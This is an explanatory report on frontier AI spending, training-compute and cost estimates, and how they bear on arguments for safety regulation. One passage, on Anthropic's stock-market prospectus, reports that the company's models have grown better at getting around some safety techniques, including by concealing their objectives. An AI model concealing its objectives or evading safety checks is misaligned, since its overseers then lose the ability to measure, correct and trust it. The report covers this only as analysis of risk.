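# Investment and Capability Trends in Frontier AI and the Stakes of Safety Regulation

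## The chain of reasoning from spending to safety requirements

Frontier AI systems are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train them, and each year these companies spend several times more on training than they did the year before. Should regulators require stronger proof of safety as this spending grows, and if so, how much stronger?

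The argument for tying safety requirements to AI investment has several steps: money buys computing power, computing power makes models more capable, more capable models could do more harm, and the size of the possible harm determines how much proof of safety the public should want. Any of these steps could fail while the others hold. High spending alone doesn't justify safety requirements, since a film can cost $300 million without anyone asking the studio to prove that it is harmless. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* that the cost of training a frontier model grows about 3.5-fold a year and the computation used about 5-fold.

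### What the money buys

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, together with a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets the parameters. A developer typically starts by having the model predict the next word or part of a word in enormous quantities of text, and adjusts the parameters so that later predictions are slightly better. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Inference is running the finished model, which happens whenever somebody types a question into a chatbot. A single answer costs very little, but OpenAI has around a billion users. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the company used about half of its computing power in 2025 for inference and the other half for research and training.

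Both jobs run on specialized chips that do huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once. Analysts convert the capacity of different chips into "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100 chip. A data center houses, powers and cools the chips, and connects them so that many thousands can work on one training run. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s.

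A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as one multiplication or one addition. The total number of FLOP in a training run is its training compute. Researchers use it to compare runs that used different chips at different prices. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run, for the model Grok 4, took roughly 5×10^26 FLOP. One H100 chip, running at its peak speed of about a thousand trillion operations a second, would need about 16,000 years to do the same work. Developers finish in months because they use many chips at once.

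Reports of "AI spending" mix two kinds of figure. Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. A compute bill is what a developer pays over a year to use those assets. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Suppose a cloud company buys 1,000 H100s and rents them out at $2 an hour each, which Epoch AI treats as the general industry rate in estimating OpenAI's 2024 costs. A developer that rents all of them for a year has a compute bill of about $17.5 million. The cloud company spent more than that up front and recovers the money through rent, so adding the two figures counts the same chips twice. Real bills are far larger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports the expense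 for the six months to the end of June 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was $16.286 billion.

### Where the argument came from

The first half of the argument dates from May 2018, when Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and Danny Hernandez wrote *AI and compute* (2018) at OpenAI. *AI and compute* estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems and found that the largest runs had doubled in size every 3.4 months since 2012. It focused on compute because compute could be counted, while the other two factors it thought drove progress, algorithms and data, were hard to track. It used the compute behind a single model rather than the size of the biggest data center because it considered the former "most likely to correlate to how powerful our best models are". The hardware for the largest runs then cost single-digit millions of dollars. *AI and compute* recommended starting work on safety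 and malicious use at once because rapid gains in capability were a reasonable possibility. It did not try to work out how capability would turn into harm, or how much safety work would be enough.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), written by 24 researchers, some of them employed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, argues that frontier AI models are hard to regulate for three reasons. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a released model, and models spread quickly through publication, imitation or theft. The paper proposes that a model's assessed risk should determine how its developer may release it. In its lowest-risk example, a chatbot that can answer elementary-school biology questions would need no extra restrictions. In its highest-risk example, an assistant can design a new pathogen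 and order its manufacture, and the developer should not release it and should consider deleting it.

That scheme works only after somebody has examined the model. To decide in advance which models to examine, Anderljung and colleagues proposed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which they thought would cost about $100 million or more in compute alone. They did not believe that any broadly capable model of the time had sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The largest training runs probably crossed the threshold in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international review of the science. By then, other writers had linked spending to danger. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for a regime of regulatory approval, moves within a few paragraphs from the growth of training budgets to the capabilities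 those budgets bought, then to the danger of abilities that appear too suddenly to guard against.

### What assurance means

All these proposals call for developers to provide what engineers call assurance, which is evidence that justifies confidence that a system's risk is below a stated level. For example, before an airline can carry passengers in a new aircraft design, the manufacturer must convince an aviation authority that the design is safe. The manufacturer's engineers bend the wings past any load they expect in service, fly the aircraft with an engine shut down, analyze how each part could fail, and give the authority the results. The authority certifies the design if it judges the evidence good enough.

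A small plane built in a garage doesn't have to meet the same standard of proof as an airliner. In the United States, experimental aircraft fly under a special certificate and special restrictions, which Anderljung and colleagues cite as a precedent for supervising AI development before release. An accident in such a plane would probably kill one or two people, and the restrictions partly substitute for the proof of safety required of an airliner. Assurance also has two dimensions: how low the risk must be, and how sure the regulator must be that it is that low. A manufacturer that claimed a tiny risk on flimsy evidence would be providing poor assurance.

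### The four links

The full argument, with what each step needs in order to hold:

1. Money buys compute. This holds if extra spending puts more chips to work for frontier developers. It weakens if the money goes into higher chip prices or salaries, or if chips sit idle for want of electricity. Chips can also go to other users, and Epoch AI points out that the top developers leave a lot of the world's AI compute unused. Nor does every dollar that a developer spends on compute end up in a large model. In 2024 most of OpenAI's research and development compute went into experiments, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the final training runs took the smaller part. One thing works the other way: chips do more operations per dollar each year, so compute can grow faster than spending.

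2. Compute buys capability. This holds if bigger runs keep producing better models. Anderljung and colleagues drew a distinction here that matters a good deal for regulation. More compute predictably lowers a model's error on its training task, but its skill at any particular job can jump, or stay flat, with little warning. A regulator may therefore be fairly sure that the next model will be better overall and have no idea whether it will be able to help design a weapon. Diminishing returns would break the link. Better algorithms cause a different kind of trouble, because they let developers reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. A legal threshold based on compute depends on models below the line being fairly harmless, and that becomes less true every year even if bigger models do keep getting better.

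3. Capability raises the possible harm. This holds if a model lets people do damage that they could not easily do before, or if the model itself could do damage by acting against its developer's intentions. Anderljung and colleagues would call a capability dangerous only where access to the model significantly raises the risk compared with having no access. If a recipe is already in every library, a model that recites it adds little. Defenses count as well, since a skill at finding software flaws also helps the people who repair them. The link breaks if defenses improve as fast as attacks, or if the scores that show rising capability say little about the world outside the test. The second worry is a live one. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes, describes an "evaluation gap": benchmark results alone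 do not reliably predict real-world risk.

4. Possible harm sets the required assurance. This is partly a judgment about values. In its simplest form it asks for the expected harm to stay constant, so that if the worst outcome becomes ten times as bad, the tolerable probability of it falls to a tenth. The link would break if no available test could demonstrate so low a probability, or if something other than proof (limits on who may use the model, for instance) cut the risk at less cost. It would also break if the benefits lost through delay outweighed the harm avoided.

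The last of the four has the least settled practice behind it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that frontier AI has no standard relating the required level of confidence to how critical a system is, so developers must work out for themselves "how much safety assurance is enough". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a menu of assurance levels that would set how much effort an audit needs in different contexts. Specialists widely support the general principle, though applying it is harder. In a survey of 51 experts that Anderljung and colleagues cite, 94% agreed that AI developers should increase outside scrutiny in proportion to the capabilities of their models.

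Even if all four links in the chain hold, growth in spending shows only that regulators should require more proof of safety, not how much more. A 3.5-fold rise in training budgets does not justify requiring 3.5 times as much proof. Capability has no natural unit, so the meaning of "twice as capable" depends on the test, and the harm a capable model can do depends heavily on who has access to it and what defenses they meet. Setting the amount of proof requires an estimate of the harm itself.

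### Three claims about investment

People cite the size of AI investment to support three different claims: that it predicts capability, that it makes safety work affordable, and that it creates pressure against safety work. All three could be true, but they rest on different evidence and lead to different policies.

The claim that investment predicts capability is a forecast that combines two steps, from money to compute and from compute to capability. Garfinkel raised an early objection in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*: if compute had been growing faster than people realized, then each unit of it had been producing less progress than they realized, and such fast growth was also likely to reach financial limits sooner. Garfinkel observed that people in most fields see a steep rise in research spending as a bad sign. Drug companies worry because their budgets have grown exponentially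 while the flow of new drugs has not. The slowdown Garfinkel thought likely has not come, and Epoch AI's index of the best models' capabilities was still rising steadily in November 2026. The objection is still a fair warning against treating growth in spending or compute as if it were progress in capability.

The claim that developers can afford safety requirements concerns only their budgets, so it could be true even if their spending bought no capability. Anderljung and colleagues counted affordability among the advantages of a FLOP threshold. They reasoned that compute is expensive, so a developer that crosses the threshold can probably pay for compliance, while small companies and universities stay below it. This is hard to dispute for the largest developers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, puts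 the company's money on hand at $131 billion.

But a lack of money is not always the problem. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic said this may reduce its ability to measure how well the models are aligned (roughly, whether they pursue the goals their developers intend). A large budget can pay for research into better tests, but it cannot guarantee that regulators will have them by the time the next model is ready.

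A developer that has signed a contract for computing capacity owes the money whether or not its newest model is on sale, so every extra month of testing costs it money and gives it an incentive to release sooner. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that the company's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time, and that a slowdown in demand would sharply reduce its margins. Competition adds to the pressure. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic maintains that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI systems to take over the work of improving AI.

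Some incentives counter the financial pressure on developers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. Stockholders also have selfish reasons to want to avoid a disaster. Nolan reported that Anthropic warned in the same prospectus that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies list risks in prospectuses partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but it does show that the company thinks the loss could exceed what insurers could pay. None of this establishes that any developer has cut a safety test short to meet a bill, but it gives regulators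 a reason to have someone other than the developer judge the safety evidence, however much of it they decide to require.

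## How training compute is estimated and how fast it has grown

Testing the first link in the chain, from money to compute, requires figures for each model's training compute, which most frontier developers no longer publish. Researchers and journalists mostly use estimates that Epoch AI derives from whatever developers have disclosed. The estimated growth rate across many models is more reliable than the estimate for any single model, which can be badly wrong, but less evidence for that rate has been available since early 2025.

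### Counting operations and counting chips

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database of models, sets out two main methods. The first counts the arithmetic. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. This "forward pass" produces a prediction. A "backward pass" then works out how to change the parameters so that the prediction improves. It costs about twice as much, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, because for each layer of the model the computer has to calculate how the error depends on the layer's parameters and also how it depends on the layer's input. Two operations forward and four backward make six:

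training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer trains a model on the same text twice, the text's tokens count twice. Many recent models use only some of their parameters to process each token, and for those models only the active parameters count.

The 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its model had 213 million parameters and was trained for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 213 million × 7.5 billion, or about 9.6×10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI also counted the operations layer by layer and got 7.0×10^18. Most of the gap comes from about 62 million parameters in lookup tables that turn words into numbers, which takes no arithmetic. Without them, the formula gives 6.8×10^18. These tables make up a much smaller share of a large model, so the formula is more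 accurate for large models.

The second method counts hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Chips in large training runs typically reach 30–50% of their peak speed, a share called utilization, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. OpenAI disclosed that training iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days of work by one V100, an older Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second. Assuming 30% utilization, that is 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 trillion × 0.3, or 8.1×10^21 FLOP. At 50%, it would be 1.35×10^22 FLOP.

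Outsiders have to guess the precision of the numbers used in training as well as the utilization. Chips work faster on less precise numbers. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, about twice its speed on 16-bit ones. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours to train. At normal utilization, that much chip time yields between 2.6×10^26 and 4.4×10^26 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, and between 5.3×10^26 and 8.8×10^26 with 8-bit numbers. The published estimate of about 5×10^26 is a sensible middle value, but the chip-hours figure is based on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI calls "often vague".

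Some developers disclose too little for either method. Epoch AI then estimates compute from test scores. It takes models whose compute it knows, fits a curve of score against compute for each of many tests, and reads off how much compute would normally produce the scores of the undisclosed model. These estimates are better than nothing, but they assume that compute predicts capability. Using them to show that more compute makes models more capable would therefore be circular, and Epoch AI warns that such analyses should leave them out.

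Each entry in the database carries a confidence grade. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the data, explains what earns each one:

- Confident: the true value probably lies within a factor of 3 of the estimate. A technical paper stating that a model trained on 30,000 H100s for 45 days would qualify.
- Likely: within a factor of 10. The method is the same, but the inputs come from a detailed leak, say, or an engineer's remarks on a podcast.
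- Speculative: within a factor of 31. The estimate might rest on the compute behind other models of similar ability.

"Probably" here means with 90% confidence. GPT-4 is in the speculative group. At the current trend, training compute takes more than two years to grow by a factor of 31, so a speculative figure is too imprecise to show whether one developer's model used more compute than another's from about the same date.

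### The fivefold trend

Growth in training compute is easier to estimate than the compute of any single run, because errors in individual estimates partly cancel and because the growth has been so large. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, for a total increase of about 10,000-fold. The estimate covers models that were among the five largest by compute when they were released. Its 90% interval is 4-fold to 6-fold a year. Over three years, the low end would mean 64 times as much compute and the high end 216 times.

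The growth rate of training compute depends somewhat on which models one counts. In a 2024 analysis of the ten largest language models at any time, Epoch AI found growth of 5.0-fold a year after mid-2020, with a wide interval of 3.1 to 7.3. For the ten largest AI models of any kind, the rate after 2018 was 4.2-fold a year. It fell to 3.3-fold when Epoch AI included two versions of AlphaGo, a Go-playing system that used an enormous amount of compute for its time, mostly to simulate games. Epoch AI also examined three large developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and found that each had scaled up its largest models 5-fold to 7-fold a year. It summarized the overall growth as 4-fold to 5-fold a year, which holds under most reasonable choices of models.

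All these rates are well below the one that Amodei and Hernandez reported in 2018, which was a doubling every 3.4 months, or more than 11-fold growth a year. Epoch AI also found a slowdown around 2018. It tentatively suggested that early experiments were small compared with the computers already available, so developers could increase training compute quickly by using more of what they had. Past about 10^22 FLOP, it suggested, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips.

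We can test a trend by checking whether it would have predicted later models. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took about 3×10^23 FLOP. Growth of 4-fold a year from there would have put the largest model at 1×10^25 FLOP when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and growth of 5-fold would have put it at 3×10^25. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2×10^25. For Google's Gemini Ultra, nine months later, the same growth rates give 4×10^25 to 8×10^25, against an estimate of 5×10^25. This test somewhat favors the trend, because the researchers chose the growth rates using data that included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. With only the data from before GPT-3, they would have considered any rate between 3-fold and 7-fold a year.

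Our World in Data reported on December 2, 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had replaced Grok 4 as the model with the highest training compute estimate in Epoch AI's database, at about 9.4×10^26 FLOP. OpenAI called it the company's largest training run and said it used more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The chips were Nvidia Blackwells, each roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100. At 40% utilization, 100,000 of them would perform 9.4×10^26 operations in about three and a half months, so the estimate is consistent with OpenAI's chip count.

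The new record is lower than the trend would suggest. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, fourteen months before GPT-6 Astra. Growth of 5-fold a year would have multiplied the largest run by more than six in that time, but the record less than doubled. From GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra, it grew about 3.6-fold a year, although GPT-3 was unusually large for its date, which makes the growth since then look slower. Growth in the largest runs may have slowed, or a developer may have trained a larger model without disclosing it, and the public data isn't enough to tell which.

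### More chips, longer runs, better chips

A developer can put more compute into a training run by using more chips, using faster chips or training for longer. Epoch AI measured all three for the largest models since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplied growth rates into sums, more chips account for about 40% of the increase, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest.

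Multiplying the three growth rates gives 3.6-fold a year, whereas compute for the same group of models grew 4.2-fold a year. The two figures differ because developers disclose different details about different models, so each rate comes from a slightly different set of models. Among the models with all three details, the product grew 4.3-fold a year, close to the 4.2-fold growth in compute. Utilization may also have improved by about 1.1-fold a year, but that estimate is based on only 22 models.

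Growth in training compute is also the product of growth in spending and growth in the compute that each dollar buys. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips rises 1.49-fold a year. Together these give growth of about 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured 5-fold. Spending here includes the cost of both using more chips and running them for longer.

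The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the numbers aren't independent. Epoch AI estimated the cost of Grok 4, for instance, by multiplying its estimate of the chip-hours by a rental price, so an error in the chip-hours would distort both cost and compute. The compute trend also starts in 2020 and the chip figure in 2023, and chips have improved unevenly. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. Training runs also use chips bought a year or two earlier, at the prices of the time. Finally, the check is easy to pass. In its work on run length, Epoch AI used a slower rate of chip improvement, 1.35-fold a year, which would give 4.7-fold growth in compute and agree just as well. The check would catch only a large error, such as a cost trend that was really 2-fold or 10-fold.

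It is still good enough to show where the growth comes from. About three quarters of the growth, again on a logarithmic scale, comes from higher spending, and a quarter comes from chips that provide more compute per dollar. Larger budgets have so far continued to buy more compute. If developers stopped increasing their training budgets, compute would grow only about 1.5-fold a year.

### The limit on run length

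Chips and budgets can keep growing for some time, but training runs can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI estimates, from 38 models released since 2020, that the length of training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5). It also estimates that a run longer than about 8.6 months is a mistake.

The reason is that a developer commits to the methods and chips available when it starts a run. If it starts three months later and finishes on the same day, it has less time to train but better methods and chips. Suppose methods and chips together improve at a steady rate g, so that delaying the start by t years multiplies what each day of training achieves by e^(gt). A run of L years that must end on a fixed date then achieves an amount proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve 3-fold a year and chips 1.35-fold, or 4.05-fold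 together. The natural logarithm of 4.05 is 1.40, so the best length is 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months.

By the same formula, a run of six months or a full year achieves only about 6% less than one at the 8.6-month limit. The last couple of months before the limit therefore add very little, and a developer that pays for chips by the hour might reasonably stop sooner. The limit also gets shorter as research speeds up. If methods improve 6-fold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length is less than six months.

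If runs keep lengthening at the recent rate, they will reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, longer runs would no longer add to growth. If more and faster chips contributed as before, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold, or 45-fold over three years instead of 125-fold. Epoch AI notes that developers could make up the difference with more chips, either by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several of them. OpenAI seems to be adding chips. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports plans to bring 400,000 online after GPT-6 Astra. But using more chips at once requires more data centers and electricity at once, and somebody has to pay for those up front.

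### Models without figures

About half of the 1,102 models that Epoch AI classes as notable have no compute figure, and many of those without one are the newest leading models, as Our World in Data points out. The seven largest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google, with none for Anthropic's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges in a footnote that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025.

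The gaps in disclosure are unlikely to be random, since some companies have reason to hint at how much computing power they have, while others want to keep their plans from rivals. The largest public estimate is therefore best read as a minimum for the largest training run. The effect of the gaps on the estimated growth rate is less clear, because it depends on whether the developers that disclose nothing are scaling up faster or slower than the others.

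Growth in a developer's total computing capacity is an indirect check on the training trend. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centers it rents had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Chips also improved over this period, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4-fold a year, from roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. This is consistent with the low end of the training trend, but individual training runs may have grown at a different rate, because OpenAI also uses this capacity to serve its customers and try out ideas.

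### Compute outside the final run

The 6 × parameters × tokens formula suits pretraining, the text-prediction stage, but it leaves out post-training, the stage that follows, which uses a growing amount of compute. Post-training increasingly consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for successful attempts. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that until recently most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, so leaving out post-training made an estimate only about 1% too low. Around September 2024, developers found more effective ways to use post-training. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute about 10-fold and get the same performance. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports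 xAI's statement that it used 10 times as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as on Grok 3.

The compute used for reinforcement learning is hard to estimate because the model generates huge numbers of attempts, and outsiders can't work out how many from the amount of pretraining text. Chips are also less busy when generating attempts, so an hour of chip time yields fewer FLOP than it would in pretraining. Epoch AI's rules aren't entirely clear on whether to include post-training in the total, though this hardly mattered when post-training was 1% of training compute. *Estimation* puts the compute for fine-tuning, a form of post-training, in a separate column, while the description that Our World in Data reproduces includes it in the total.

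A developer can have a large model write synthetic training text for a smaller one. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute that went into the larger one, and nobody has settled this. The same question arises with GPT-6 Astra, since OpenAI told reporters that other models had, for the first time, played a significant part in supervising its training, according to Axios.

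Experiments are the largest omission. Developers test ideas at smaller scale before a big run, and they train some models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. These are shares of spending, and final runs' share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher because experiments use chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu also point out that a competitor who learns which ideas worked could skip much of the exploration and reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost.

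Compute for final training runs grows at the same rate as total research and development compute if its share of that total stays constant, but the share can change from one model to the next. GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Over the same period, OpenAI's annual spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion to about $9 billion, according to estimates used by Epoch AI.

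## What a training run and a frontier developer cost

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware OpenAI used to train GPT-4 cost about $800 million, but that the training run cost only about $40 million. The run cost less because OpenAI could use the same chips for other work before and after. A developer's total spending is far higher than either figure. Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 alone was nearly $10 billion.

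### The value a run uses up

Cottier and colleagues charged each run for the value its hardware lost while the run lasted, plus electricity. Accountants call this amortizing the hardware. The researchers began with the price of the chips, added about 64% for the rest of the server and a further 23% for the network between servers, and then marked the total down for age. Chips were gaining about 38% a year in performance per dollar, so a year after a chip came out, the same performance cost only about 72% as much. In formulas:

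value at start ≈ purchase cost × 0.72^(years since the chip came out)

cost of run ≈ value at start × 0.32 × length of run in years + electricity

The 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the hardware is losing value when the run begins. The loss over a full year is 28%, because the hardware loses less each day as its value falls. If a cluster cost $100 million and its chips came out a year before training starts, it is worth $72 million at the start, and a 90-day run uses up about $6 million of that. The purchase price still matters to a newcomer, who needs the whole $100 million before training anything.

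The cost of training Google's models is harder to estimate because Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and doesn't sell them. Cottier and colleagues estimated what a TPU costs to make and what a comparable Nvidia chip would sell for, and used a value in between, about $5,000 per TPU. This helps explain why their estimate for Gemini Ultra is only $30 million, although the model took more than twice as much compute as GPT-4. It's uncertain which of the two models cost more, because the researchers consider their estimates accurate to within a factor of three or four for models trained on Nvidia chips and a factor of five for models trained on TPUs.

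As a check, they also multiplied each run's chip-hours by the price of renting the chips from a cloud company. The results were about twice as high on average. This is roughly as expected, because a rental price also covers the cloud company's other costs and its profit, and large developers either own their chips or negotiate discounts.

Developers' figures for two models provide a check on both methods. Meta's OPT-175B cost $1.98 million to train according to its training log, compared with a rental estimate of $1.5 million and an amortized estimate of $0.7 million. For BLOOM, an open model by a large group of researchers, the project's budget implied about $1.2 million for the final run, compared with a rental estimate of $2 million and an amortized estimate of $0.8 million. The amortized estimate was too low both times, so the $40 million estimate for GPT-4 may also be too low. It also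 excludes the cost of data center buildings and of acquiring training data.

### Chips, staff and electricity

AI chips made up 44% of the cost of an average training run, other server parts 29%, the network 17% and electricity 9%. These shares leave out the cost of staff and of earlier experiments, so Cottier and colleagues used a third method to estimate the full development cost of GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B.

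They estimated staff costs from the list of contributors to each model. For most models, they assumed that a typical contributor spent about 20% of their working time on the project and cost the company about $330,000 a year, including equity. Research staff accounted for 29–49% of the total cost, hardware for 47–64% and electricity for 2–6%. The hardware costs included server parts other than AI chips, at 15–22% of the total, and the network, at 9–13%. Gemini Ultra had the highest proportion of staff costs, at 49%, and listed 941 contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4. Excluding equity, which is hard to value in a young private company, staff accounted for 19–33% of the total.

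Hardware costs for GPT-4's whole development were about $90 million, more than twice the cost of the final training run. With salaries, the model probably cost well over $100 million to develop.

### How fast the cost of a run is growing

The first version of the study covered 45 models, each among the ten with the most training compute when it came out. The researchers' summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), reports that training costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. A revised version with 41 models found the same growth rate, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Costs estimated from rental prices grew 2.5-fold a year. Changing the depreciation rate moved costs by 10–30% but barely affected their growth. Excluding models trained on TPUs had a larger effect, raising growth to about 3-fold a year.

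The 2024 estimate was that costs grew 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI, where several of the researchers worked, now gives 3.5-fold a year on its dashboard, without an uncertainty interval or an explanation of the change. Over three years, costs would grow 14-fold at the earlier rate and 43-fold at the newer one.

The starting date may be part of the explanation. Epoch AI's compute trend starts in 2020 and covers only language models, and the cost figure may too, whereas the 2024 study went back to 2016 and included systems for playing games and recognizing images. Epoch AI's table of costs by model, which still gives the 2.4-fold rate, allows a rough test. Google's translation model GNMT cost about $200,000 in 2016 and Grok 4 about $500 million in 2025, which is 2.4-fold growth a year. Starting instead from GPT-3, at $2 million in 2020, gives 2.9-fold. GPT-3 was unusually large for its time, so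 a trend line through all the models since 2020 could well be steeper.

The cost estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-4 use different methods. Epoch AI based its Grok 4 estimate on a rental price of about $2 per chip-hour, while the GPT-4 figure is amortized. If renting still costs about twice the amortized amount, Grok 4's amortized cost was closer to $250 million, and growth since GPT-4 would be about 2.2-fold a year instead of 3.0-fold.

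It's also possible that Epoch AI calculated the 3.5-fold figure by dividing the growth in compute by the improvement in chips, which gives about 3.4. In that case, the agreement between the cost and compute trends would not be evidence for either. The costs of individual models support an estimate of 2-fold to 3-fold annual growth since GPT-4, although the table may be missing the most expensive recent models.

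### The billion-dollar forecast

Cottier and colleagues predicted that the largest training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. They started from GPT-4's cost of $40 million in March 2023 and assumed growth of 2.4-fold a year. In an April 2024 interview they cite, Dario Amodei said that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. The most expensive 2024 model in Epoch AI's table is Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, at $50 million, but the table has no costs for any of Anthropic's models.

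Public estimates of the cost of a training run are still below $1 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the highest of Epoch AI's cost estimates to date. In July 2026 the record was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two months later, with nearly twice Grok 4's estimated training compute. It would have cost about $940 million at Grok 4's cost per FLOP, or about $590 million if the cost per FLOP has fallen in line with chip improvements since Grok 4.

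The forecast therefore looks slightly early, but the errors in these estimates are larger than the gap. A billion-dollar run may already have happened without anyone outside the company being able to tell.

### Why the final run is a small part of the bill

A developer pays for the final training run once per model. It also pays for the experiments beforehand, for fine-tuning and testing afterwards, and for inference as long as customers use the model.

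Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, with a middle estimate of 2.2. Their evidence was limited. The smaller versions of GPT-3 alone added 14% to the compute of the main run. The developers of OPT-175B put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run, and the BLOOM project used about 63% of its compute on smaller models.

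Company accounts suggest a larger multiple. Denain and Wu's estimates imply that in 2024 OpenAI spent about ten times as much on research and development compute as on final runs. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, the multiples are about four and eight. The 2024 study counted work on one model, while a company's research bill also covers abandoned projects and early work on later models. The company figure is a better measure of what it costs to stay at the frontier, because every developer has to pay for some projects that fail.

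Epoch AI has broken down the full expenses of three developers. The shares below follow from its figures.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development compute, including final runs | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other costs | counted with staff | 27% | 15% |
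| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |

The Chinese companies' figures come from their stock-market listing documents. The Anthropic figures are based on reports in The Information, a technology news site, including a projection that Anthropic had labeled optimistic. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative.

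Together with Denain and Wu's shares, these figures imply that final runs made up about 10% of MiniMax's total spending and 7% of Z.ai's, assuming the periods are comparable. If Anthropic devoted the same share of its research compute to final runs as OpenAI did in 2024, its final runs in 2025 cost about $400 million, or 4% of its expenses.

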